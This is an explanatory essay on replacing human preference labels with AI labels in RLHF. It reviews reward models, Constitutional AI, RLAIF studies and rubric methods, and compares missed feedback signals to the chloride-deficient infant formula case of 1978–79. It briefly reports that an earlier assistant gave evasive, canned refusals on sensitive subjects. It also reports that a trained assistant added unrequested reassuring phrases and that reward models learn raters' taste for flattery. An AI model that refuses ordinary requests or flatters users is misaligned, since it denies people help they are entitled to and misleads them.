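# Replacing human feedback with AI feedback, and how to find what the replacement leaves out

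## How models learn from feedback, and what could go missing

A language model that has only learned to predict text is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which relies partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. People used to make nearly all of these judgments, but language models now make many of them.

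The standard method for using such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's question, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the first model against the reward model's scores. They use a reward model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The book's chapter *Preference Data* adds a practical reason, which is that people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

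### From one choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a course built on the book, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B says the colour comes from light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A. That choice is the label, and the prompt, the two responses and the label together make one record of preference data. The label records only that A was better than B, not that A is correct. A pair of wrong answers can still yield a useful label if one is less wrong.

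The reward model is usually a language model with one alteration: at the end of a response it outputs a single number, the score, instead of a next word. To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

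where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose the reward model scores both sky answers at 0.2 before training. The formula then gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, although the rater chose A. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss −log σ(s(A) − s(B)), which is 0.69 for this pair, and this raises A's score relative to B's. Once A's score is 3 higher than B's, the loss is down to 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Any single pair changes the model only slightly, but over many thousands of pairs the model comes to give higher scores to answers with whatever features regularly distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, even on prompts no rater saw.

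In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements and optimising hard against it produces high-scoring answers that read badly. If the sky pair and others like it have led the reward model to score answers that name a mechanism above vague ones, the finished assistant will tend to name mechanisms when someone asks about the tides. Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead applies the same logistic function to the language model's own probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers.

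No step in this chain requires a record of why the rater chose A. Accuracy is the obvious guess, but A is also more formal than B and has no filler. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists what a single score has to compress: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used. Some developers left the criteria open on purpose, so their datasets come with no list of what the raters' choices reflect. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, in which the researchers mostly let their raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

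### Prompts, candidate responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses).

Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response the rater preferred. The label can record a preference only where the two responses differ. If both responses in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the labels can't be used to learn which values the raters favour, however carefully they choose. Movva and colleagues call the features on which responses vary "measurable preferences" and the features that predict the label "expressed preferences".

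A model can supply the prompts, the responses or the labels. Models already wrote most candidate responses when people did all the labelling, so "human feedback" has for years meant people's judgments of text written by models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced only the labels. It kept the prompts and responses from 155,577 pairs on Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of the visitor to pick the better response. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) replaced all three parts. One small model played the users, working from short descriptions of imaginary people, and also wrote both candidate responses. A second model compared each pair 32 times with the order shuffled, and the majority verdict became the label.

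These are different replacements, and a test suited to one can miss problems in the other. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and the human ones for the same prompt and pair of responses. That definition fits the Gemini relabelling well. But even if a dataset's labels matched human labels on every pair, so that it had no bias in this sense, its prompts could be ones few people would ask, or its responses could be so alike that the labels carry little information.

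### Why developers switched

The most obvious reason to replace human feedback with AI feedback is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than one cent. Human labour costs roughly the same from year to year, while the price of a given level of model performance keeps falling.

Human data are slow as well. In Lambert's account, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. The data also become less useful as training continues, because the most useful comparisons are between answers from a recent version of the model. AI labels were at first too poor to be a good alternative. In *Lecture 7* of the course, Lambert says that models were not reliable enough to supervise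 anything until those of GPT-4's class arrived. Anthropic introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in 2022 with its Constitutional AI method, and the approach eventually became a default.

Banerjee and colleagues compared models trained on human and synthetic data at equal cost. They priced a human pair at $1.30, an estimate based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and a synthetic pair at about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarisation, so $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or roughly 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. Models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Models trained on human helpfulness data stayed near their starting point until the budget reached $13,000, where they overtook the best synthetic result in two of three model families. On summarisation, the models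 trained on human data never caught up with those trained on synthetic data.

For a developer with a few hundred dollars, that settles the matter. It tells us less about what the two kinds of data contain, because the scores in these experiments also came from an AI, a judge model that compared each trained model's answer with a reference answer. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about overall quality, but a sample of 50 could miss a feature that decides one comparison in a hundred, even if the judge got it wrong every time.

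Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from the early debates about AI feedback that human data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI data are the reverse. Noise is random error, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and it roughly cancels out over many labels. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so collecting more labels doesn't reduce it. If a judge model prefers answers with headings, a million of its labels will show the same preference, and the reward model will learn to treat headings as part of quality.

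The rule deserves some caution because human raters are biased too. Lambert lists several of their biases, including favouring flattery, length and certain formatting, and being swayed by how an answer opens. Human labels count as "low bias" partly by definition, since human preference is the target, and only relative to the preferences of people like the raters. Still, the rule is right about the danger, because faults in AI labels are likely to be consistent, and consistent faults are the ones that training picks up.

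### Where practice stands in 2026

Models now write prompts, generate responses, label preferences and check answers throughout post-training. Lambert thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human-written data for the example answers that models learn to imitate. He is less sure about preference data. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human labels, but the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage that is hard to copy, and the balance of human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown. Lambert also suggests that part of the value of human data may come from the prompts people provide or the feedback they give unintentionally, rather than from their labels.

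The chip maker NVIDIA publishes more about how it trains its models than most developers do. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it trained a generative reward model, which reasons in text before giving scores, on two sets of human preferences plus a synthetic set for safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused that mixture. By October 2026, NVIDIA had added a step between the reward model and the final model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, with newly collected preference data in the blend. The larger model, Super, then learned from that teacher and several others by distillation. Super wrote answers, and training moved its probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) towards the teacher's. Any information in the original judgments therefore had to pass through a reward model and a teacher before it reached the model that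 people use.

Spending on human experts is consistent with Lambert's remark about moats. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), citing The Information in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, reports that Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to assess model output, had half-year revenue of $614 million, up 70% on the year before. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The figure covers expert data and evaluation in general, so we can't tell from it how many preference labels anyone bought, but laboratories that had stopped needing human judgment probably wouldn't spend this much.

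### What "missing" would mean

A missing signal is information in human feedback that affects the trained model and is absent from the AI feedback replacing it. In the sky example, suppose a third candidate, C, explains scattering correctly in everyday words. Raters who don't know the term "Rayleigh scattering" may well choose C over A because they can understand it. A judge model that understands both answers easily might choose A as the more precise. Training on the raters' choices would push the assistant towards plain words, and switching to the judge's choices would remove that pressure without anyone intending it. A win rate computed by a similar judge could even go up.

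The definition excludes random differences between human and AI labels, since they push the trained model in no particular direction. Losing a signal can also improve the assistant, as happens when human raters reward flattery and a judge model does not.

How hard a gap is to find depends on how it came about.

- **Known but not checked.** The developer knows that raters care about plain language, perhaps because the labelling instructions ask for it, and never tests whether the AI labels reflect it. Finding the gap takes one measurement that somebody neglected to make.
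- **Lost in processing.** The raters supplied the information and a later step threw it away. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which training then reduced to a bare choice between two answers. Comparing the data before and after each step will expose a loss of this kind, though the loss may turn out to be harmless. Meta used the strength of raters' preferences in training Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3, having seen diminishing gains.
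- **Never named.** The raters responded to something that appears in no instruction, rubric or test. A targeted check is impossible, because somebody would have to name the thing in order to check for it. That leaves open-ended comparison of the data, or waiting for the trained model to misbehave.

Lambert describes the link from feedback data to model behaviour as "largely unaudited", so for most models nobody outside the laboratory can tell which of these gaps exist, if any.

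Infant formula, which has a longer record than AI feedback, also replaces something that people produce and that nobody had fully described. Its makers, too, worked from a list of components they knew to matter. More than once, a formula went on sale without something infants needed, and this was discovered only after children fell ill. One such case involved chloride in the United States at the end of the 1970s. Whether feedback data can fail in this way needs to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt the parallel. Breast milk is close to a complete food for a young infant, whereas human labels reflect haste and vanity as well as whatever is worth keeping. A baby on formula may eat nothing else, while a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any feedback. Chloride was also a known substance, so the formula cases may have been failures to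 check for something known.

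## Experiments that replaced human labels with AI labels

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained models on AI labels to test whether human labels hold something important that AI labels lack, and the models mostly came out no worse than those trained on human labels. The AI raters were models of the GPT-4 generation or older, far weaker than the models that label data now, so these results may understate how well an AI can stand in for a person.

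### Constitutional AI

The crowdworkers who labelled the answers of Anthropic's earlier assistant had rewarded evasion, so it often refused to discuss sensitive subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would engage with a harmful request and explain its objection, and they wanted to train it without collecting new human labels for harm.

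Their method begins with critique and revision. The researchers took a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round used one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it stayed useful.

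The next stage uses AI feedback in the strict sense. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model receives the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the pair of probabilities that the feedback model assigns to A and B, so a close call might be recorded as 0.6 to 0.4. These labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost certain of every choice, and the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 to stop the trained assistant from giving extreme responses. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

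The experiment replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed both kinds of label for both purposes, and that they used only AI labels for harmlessness to show that the technique worked. The model that wrote the first answers, critiques and revisions had also learned from human helpfulness labels. Whatever the raters knew about clarity or tact could therefore still reach the assistant through the helpfulness data.

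Crowdworkers then held conversations in which two models answered at each turn, and chose the better answer. They found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and the constitutional models were almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat biased towards the AI labels, because Anthropic had collected the human harmlessness labels under older instructions that did not discourage evasion, but told the crowdworkers judging the final models to prefer answers that gave reasons. The mismatch also shows an advantage of AI labels. A developer who changes the standard can rewrite a principle and relabel everything, while old human labels still reflect the old standard.

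Bai and colleagues argue that publishing tens of thousands of human labels reveals little about what a model learns from them, because nobody can read them all and sum up their effect, whereas anyone can read 16 principles. Even so, the trained assistant picked up a habit that no principle called for. After too much training, it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts, including a question about whether white people are superior. The researchers also saw overly harsh replies, and rewording some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

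### The same pairs, labelled twice

Because Anthropic's comparison changed several things at once, it left open whether AI labels are as good as human ones on the same data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they kept the prompts and candidate responses from an existing dataset of human preferences and had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 model relabel the pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same small model with reinforcement learning. The baseline was the small model before this training.

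The labelling model's choices depended partly on the order of the summaries. On 18% of pairs, it chose the same position, usually the first, even after the researchers swapped the two summaries. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so on 56% of pairs. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

People judged the finished models. Three raters assessed each of about 2,000 items. They ranked the answers without ties or, for harmlessness, marked each answer as harmful or not.

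| Human raters' verdict | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answer preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Answer harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Against the model trained on human labels, the model trained on AI labels won 50% of the summary comparisons and 52% of the helpful-dialogue comparisons, and neither result was distinguishable from an even split. Length explains part of the gain over the baseline, since both models wrote summaries more than a fifth longer than the baseline's and raters tend to like longer answers. A statistical correction for length cut the summary win rates over the baseline to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, leaving them as close as before.

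This result is hard to reconcile with the view that human labels hold something irreplaceable, because the prompts and candidate responses were the same and people did the judging. The method also didn't require a labeller much larger than the model in training. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained summariser to the baseline 68% of the time.

Although the finished models tied, the reward models trained on human labels predicted human preferences better than those trained on AI labels. When Lee and colleagues tested them on human preferences held out from training, the models trained on human labels agreed with 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. The eight-point gap on helpful dialogue is sizeable, and the human labels evidently contained regularities that the AI labels did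 not.

Lee and colleagues consider the gap natural because the unseen preferences came from the same source as the human training labels. They also doubt that a reward model's accuracy is a good measure of its usefulness. In one of their tests, AI labels from a short prompt produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%) but the worse summariser. The lost regularities may therefore have been habits of particular raters that no user would miss, but the experiment can't rule out that they mattered in ways that a ranking of whole answers seldom reflects.

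### Where the gains came from

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) applied AI labelling on a much larger scale. Four models, drawn from a pool of 17, each answered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, with a new draw for each instruction. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's writing style would not indicate quality. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score and giving its reasons. The scores yielded about 340,000 preference pairs.

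To check GPT-4's judgments against people's, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs. Ties were allowed, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with individual students on 59.7% of pairs on average, while the students agreed with one another on 55% to 58%. GPT-4 agreed more often with the students' majority verdict, on 68.6% of pairs.

Their reward models may help explain the puzzle in the Google results. A version trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices with 66.8% accuracy, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human preference data to the training mix raised this to 71.0%, but almost all of the gain came on the three datasets that had supplied the added data. On the fourth, a collection of comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%. If the human labels had carried some general human judgment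 that GPT-4 lacked, accuracy should have improved there too. The labels seem instead to have added information about the conventions of particular datasets and their raters.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested the method that most open projects then used. A model first learned to imitate answers from a teacher, usually GPT-3.5, and then learned from the preferences of a stronger critic, usually GPT-4. The second step often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points. But when they used GPT-4 as the teacher and skipped the second step, the resulting models equalled or beat those trained with the usual two-step method, for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the second step added almost nothing. They concluded that nearly all of the apparent benefit of AI feedback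 came from the critic being stronger than the teacher.

A toy calculation in the same paper suggests why. It assumes that the teacher's answers are around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Training the student to copy the teacher's answers brings it to the teacher's level directly, while preference training can only raise the probability of answers the student already sometimes produces, and few of those are near that level.

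A rising win rate after AI feedback therefore doesn't show that the AI labels contain the same information as human labels. The student may have gained some of a stronger model's ability, which it could also have gained by imitating that model's answers. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending the result to human feedback, where training on preferences has often improved on imitation. They suggest that people judge answers better than they write them, so a crowdworker who would never write a long, careful answer can still recognise one. If so, human preferences add information that human-written answers lack, even though GPT-4's preferences added little to GPT-4's answers.

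One result from Google seems to conflict with this. In a variant for helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues let a model score its own answers during training, so the critic and the starting model were identical. Human raters still preferred the trained model's answers to the baseline's 66% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, training algorithms and judges, so their results may not conflict. Sharma and colleagues used the same model, with the same prompt, as critic and evaluator, so their scores measured agreement with GPT-4 or with Anthropic's Claude. A quality that people value and GPT-4 ignores could not have affected the scores of any model in the GPT-4 comparisons.

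### Keeping a few human labels

By 2025, much of the research was about how few human labels would be enough. One motive was that basic AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, according to findings described in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025). The paper also describes a hybrid method that researchers proposed in response.

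*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) sent people only the hard cases. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs, and the method subtracts the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A gap near zero or below means that it does not, and people label a batch of these pairs. Where the gap is most negative, the method reverses the label without human review. The next training set repeats each human label four times and leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels, and the cycle starts again.

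Human labels for 6% of a dialogue dataset raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and human labels for 7% of a summarisation dataset raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs made little difference. With a weaker labeller and no human labels, five cycles on the dialogue data raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. In comparisons judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the assistant trained on the partly human-labelled dialogue data beat the baseline 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels.

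The experiment drew its human labels from existing datasets, but the researchers altered those labels beforehand. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the ones that did not match its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summarisation labels. They used the altered set as ground truth throughout. Xu and colleagues argue that both datasets contain many mistakes, and they show that reversing the labels raised the dialogue win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%. Many of the reversed labels probably were mistakes, but the procedure cannot distinguish a mistake from a preference that few raters held or that few prompts brought out, because both go against the general pattern.

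The results with unaltered human labels also support replacement. Those labels gave a win rate of 51.0% on dialogue, against 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels, and 59.4% on summaries, against 59.2%. Most of the advantage of human labels in the headline figures came from a model cleaning them.

The method picks its hard cases by finding AI labels that clash with other AI labels, so it can miss errors the AI rater makes consistently. If GPT-4o always chose the technical explanation of the blue sky over the one in everyday words, the reward model would learn this as a rule and give such pairs a wide score gap, and the method would treat them as easy. People check less than 0.1% of the data in this easy region, to catch gross misunderstandings of the task. Most human effort therefore goes to pairs where the AI rater is erratic, and very little goes to pairs where it is consistently wrong, which is where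 a missing signal would be.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the most useful breakdown by type of question. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and cleaned them using both human and AI labour, with people fully checking fewer than 500,000 pairs. To extend the human work to more pairs, they relied mainly on adaptive retrieval, which finds pairs similar to each new one that people have already labelled and puts up to eight of them in the AI rater's prompt as examples. They also relabelled the human-checked set in several ways and measured agreement with the original human labels.

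| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| People and models with adaptive retrieval | 93% | 84% |

Models alone trailed unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. The larger gap on subjective pairs is consistent with AI raters missing something in matters of taste, but the original labels were not purely human. Annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, they worked from guidelines that models had drafted for each pair, and models had checked many of the objective pairs in advance. This help alone would cause unaided people to disagree with some of the labels. Annotators also discarded pairs they could not decide, which probably removed the most contested questions of taste. Part of the 93% may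 reflect familiarity with that team's conventions, because the retrieved examples came from the same human-checked set.

Liu and colleagues also measured how each kind of labelling changed a reward model's average score on a group of benchmarks. In the first round, filtering the data with models alone added 0.1 points, and human filtering added 2.3. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance had reached 83, while one without any had levelled off at about 74. A separate test showed that the benefit of human labelling depended on how the annotators worked. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, only a little more than filtering with models alone had. Written guidelines raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2. These benchmarks may not capture subtle preferences, though,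 since Liu and colleagues remark that the pairs in several of them have a clear winner.

Models alone performed poorly, but this may change. Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest models of 2025 over the whole dataset. When they combined all the models they had used into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as their best standard reward model.

### Rubrics

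Using guidelines as that project did is one of several methods that rely on rubrics. A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging answers to a specific prompt. A rubric for the question about the blue sky might give two points for naming scattering, two for explaining that blue light scatters more than red, and one for staying within one sentence. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and the total score is used as the reward.

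Rubrics have advantages over an overall verdict because each criterion is narrow enough to check, and a developer can read the list to see what training will reward. UltraFeedback's four aspects are similar, though they are the same for every prompt. Reward models trained on the separate aspect scores reached 65.2% on the WebGPT comparisons, compared with 62.0% for those trained on a single overall score, and the two did about equally well elsewhere. Part of that difference may come from the procedure, because GPT-4 scored the four answers together on the aspects but one at a time for the overall score.

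The drawback of this same design is that the rubric misses any preference nobody wrote into it. In the earlier example, one good answer uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" and the other explains scattering in everyday words. Both earn full marks on the rubric above. A person who chose the plainer answer would have recorded a preference for plain words without having to state it, but the rubric can't reward plain words until somebody adds a line about them. The training scores can't reveal the omission because they come from the same rubric.

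Giving an AI labeller more detailed instructions doesn't necessarily make it agree with people more often. Lee and colleagues asked their model which of two answers was better, either with no further guidance or with detailed guidance like that given to human raters. The detailed guidance raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries but left it almost unchanged on helpful dialogue, where it went from 67.8% to 67.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement on summaries is noise, because people agree with one another only about 73% to 77% of the time.

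Broad criteria are a partial exception. A principle that refers to a wise and polite person draws on what the judge model has learned about wisdom and politeness, which is far more than the principle states. But that knowledge comes from the judge, not the raters, so the principle won't correct the judge's blind spots. Model-written rubrics have a similar limitation. In the Skywork project, people reviewed 500 of the model-written guidelines and rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average. Reviewers can easily spot a bad criterion in such a list, but they have to think of a missing one themselves before they can notice its absence. Liu and colleagues concede that their structured protocol "may not fully capture minority preferences".

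### What the scores could register

Most of these experiments measured success by a win rate or a reward model's accuracy, both of which are averages over many answers. Something lost in the replacement affects a win rate only if it changes which answer wins often enough to move the average. A later section works out how rare a feature has to be before it no longer does. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on their trained model with the majority verdicts of their three students, on 266 pairs from three benchmarks. The model's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to the students. But the students' figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on one benchmark (68.1% against 57.1%) and nearly 15 points lower on another (46.3% against 61.0%). With at most 100 pairs per benchmark these figures are rough, but they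 differ far more than the averages do.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries side by side and noticed other differences, which the tied win rate had not shown. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented a plausible detail, such as the age of a post's author. The model trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences, or ended a summary with "How do I get over this?" when the post had implied no such question. They then had people rank 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written each summary, and found no significant difference. The patterns may have appeared by chance in the summaries they first read, or 70 examples may have been too few to detect them.

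The direct comparison at Google also tested only partial replacement, because its prompts and candidate responses came from datasets built for human raters. Banerjee and colleagues replaced the prompts and responses too when they trained their matched models in 2026, but an AI judge scored the results. None of these experiments replaced the prompts, the responses and all the labels and then had people judge the finished model at scale.

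## Infant formula without enough chloride, 1978 to 1981

Formula completely replaces breast milk for a baby who drinks nothing else, so the baby has no other source of a nutrient the formula lacks. In 1978 and 1979, two American soy formulas gave such babies too little chloride, which combines with sodium to form table salt. The manufacturer had cut the salt in these formulas because of a concern about children's health.

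### Less salt and one test fewer

By the early 1970s, doctors regarded sodium as a cause of high blood pressure, and some feared that salty food in infancy would lead to hypertension later. *Infant Formula* (Porter, 1984), a briefing for the US Congress, traces the change in recipes to 1974, when the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended less salt in infant foods, particularly formula. In 1976 the Academy's nutrition committee published minimum levels for the minerals in formula. The minimum for chloride was 11 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), close to the concentration in human milk, according to *Dietary Chloride Deficiency Syndrome* (Signorelli, Bianchetti and colleagues, 2020). A manufacturer could follow both recommendations by cutting the sodium and replacing the lost chloride with another compound, such as potassium chloride.

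Syntex Laboratories of California made Neo-Mull-Soy and CHO-Free, two infant formulas mainly for babies who could not tolerate milk. Shields (1982), in *Food and Drug Law*, used congressional hearings and inspection reports to reconstruct what happened. In December 1977, a nutritionist at the company's Illinois plant stopped the routine test for chloride. The company's president later testified that the nutritionist had thought the test was optional and had told nobody above him. On 20 March 1978, Syntex reduced the salt in both formulas and did not test the new recipes for chloride.

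The change in salt may not have been the only cause. Syntex also changed its soy protein during 1978, and the water supply to one of its plants changed. Porter reports that the protein change may have lowered the chloride substantially, while Shields thinks it probably had nothing to do with the illness. Some parents reported similar illness in babies who drank the formulas before March 1978. Because Syntex had dropped the routine test, it had no running record that could show the effect of each change. When it tested a hundred lots in 1979, only four came close to the Academy's minimum. Sixty-three contained less than 2 mmol/L of chloride, and several contained none.

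### Why the blood turns alkaline

Chloride accounts for about two-thirds of the negative charge in blood. The other main negative ion is bicarbonate, which is alkaline. The kidney gets rid of surplus bicarbonate partly through a protein called pendrin, which passes bicarbonate into the urine and takes chloride back in exchange. This exchange works only if chloride reaches the part of the kidney where pendrin works. When a baby takes in very little chloride, hardly any gets there, so the bicarbonate stays in the blood and keeps it alkaline, a condition called metabolic alkalosis. Signorelli and colleagues point out that pendrin explains why the condition persists, but that other processes start it, such as a loss of body fluid that concentrates the bicarbonate already there. Potassium in the blood also falls, even when the formula contains enough of it.

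The affected babies took in 0.3 to 0.6 mmol of chloride per kilogram of body weight a day, a tenth of the recommended amount. They stopped gaining weight, refused food, became constipated and weak, and were late to reach milestones such as sitting up.

The symptoms took time to appear. *The dietary chloride deficiency syndrome* (1980) describes twelve infants who had lived almost entirely on Neo-Mull-Soy, ten of them for three to five months before their symptoms led to a diagnosis. The formula might well have passed a short animal trial. *Alkalosis from Chloride-Deficient Neo-Mull-Soy* (1979), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that rats on a low-chloride diet with normal sodium grew normally for two to three weeks and had normal blood chemistry.

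### How a doctor in Memphis traced it

In June 1979 Shane Roy, a children's kidney specialist in Memphis, Tennessee, diagnosed metabolic alkalosis in two babies in the same week. Their condition looked like Bartter syndrome, a rare disorder in which the kidneys lose chloride into the urine. Roy had seen seven cases of it in fourteen years. Both babies were drinking the formula Neo-Mull-Soy, but Roy did not suspect it at first. He checked the product information, and the contents looked adequate.

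One clue was that the babies recovered quickly on small doses of potassium chloride, whereas people with Bartter syndrome need large doses for life. CDC's *Infant Metabolic Alkalosis and Soy-Based Formula* (1979), which the agency reissued with a new editorial note in 1996, reports that this response helped point Roy towards the formula. The babies' urine also contained almost no chloride, while urinary chloride is high in Bartter syndrome. Other doctors missed this clue. *Neo-Mull-Soy Metabolic Alkalosis* describes an eight-month-old whose doctors diagnosed Bartter syndrome and prescribed potassium chloride, indomethacin and aspirin. The paper acknowledges that the low urinary chloride could have led them to suspect the formula.

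On 24 July, Roy heard of a third baby with alkalosis, asked which formula the child was drinking, and learned it was Neo-Mull-Soy. He telephoned Syntex that day, and the company told him it had no other cases on record. A physician had already called on 2 July, but Syntex had treated the call as an inquiry rather than a report. It had asked for sample cans to check the lot numbers but had not analysed the contents. Within two days of Roy's call, Syntex had heard of two more cases in Boston and two on Staten Island, and the local health department had alerted CDC.

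CDC then surveyed children's kidney specialists across the country about any unexplained metabolic alkalosis in babies who were failing to thrive, not just confirmed Bartter syndrome. The 1996 note suggests that the narrower question might have missed the connection. The survey and other reports produced 31 cases. CDC knew what 27 of these babies had been drinking, and 26 of them had been drinking Neo-Mull-Soy. The brand had 10% to 12% of the soy formula market, so even if all 27 babies were on soy formula, only about three would be expected to be on that brand by chance.

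Laboratory analysis found about 2 mmol/L of chloride in the formula, although the product information listed 9. Syntex announced a recall on 2 August, a week after CDC learned of the Memphis cases.

Events moved quickly that week, but the formulas had already been on sale for more than a year. Parents described part of that time to a Senate subcommittee in June 1980 (U.S. Senate, *Infant Formula Act of 1980*, 1980). Barbara Gasper's paediatrician had her add corn syrup to her daughter's bottles for constipation. Janet Marcantonio said that fifteen doctors had seen her son and none had questioned the formula. Constipation and poor weight gain are common in babies, so a doctor with one such patient had little reason to blame the formula. Shields observes that the doctors who went straight to analysing the formula generally had two or more patients with similar symptoms.

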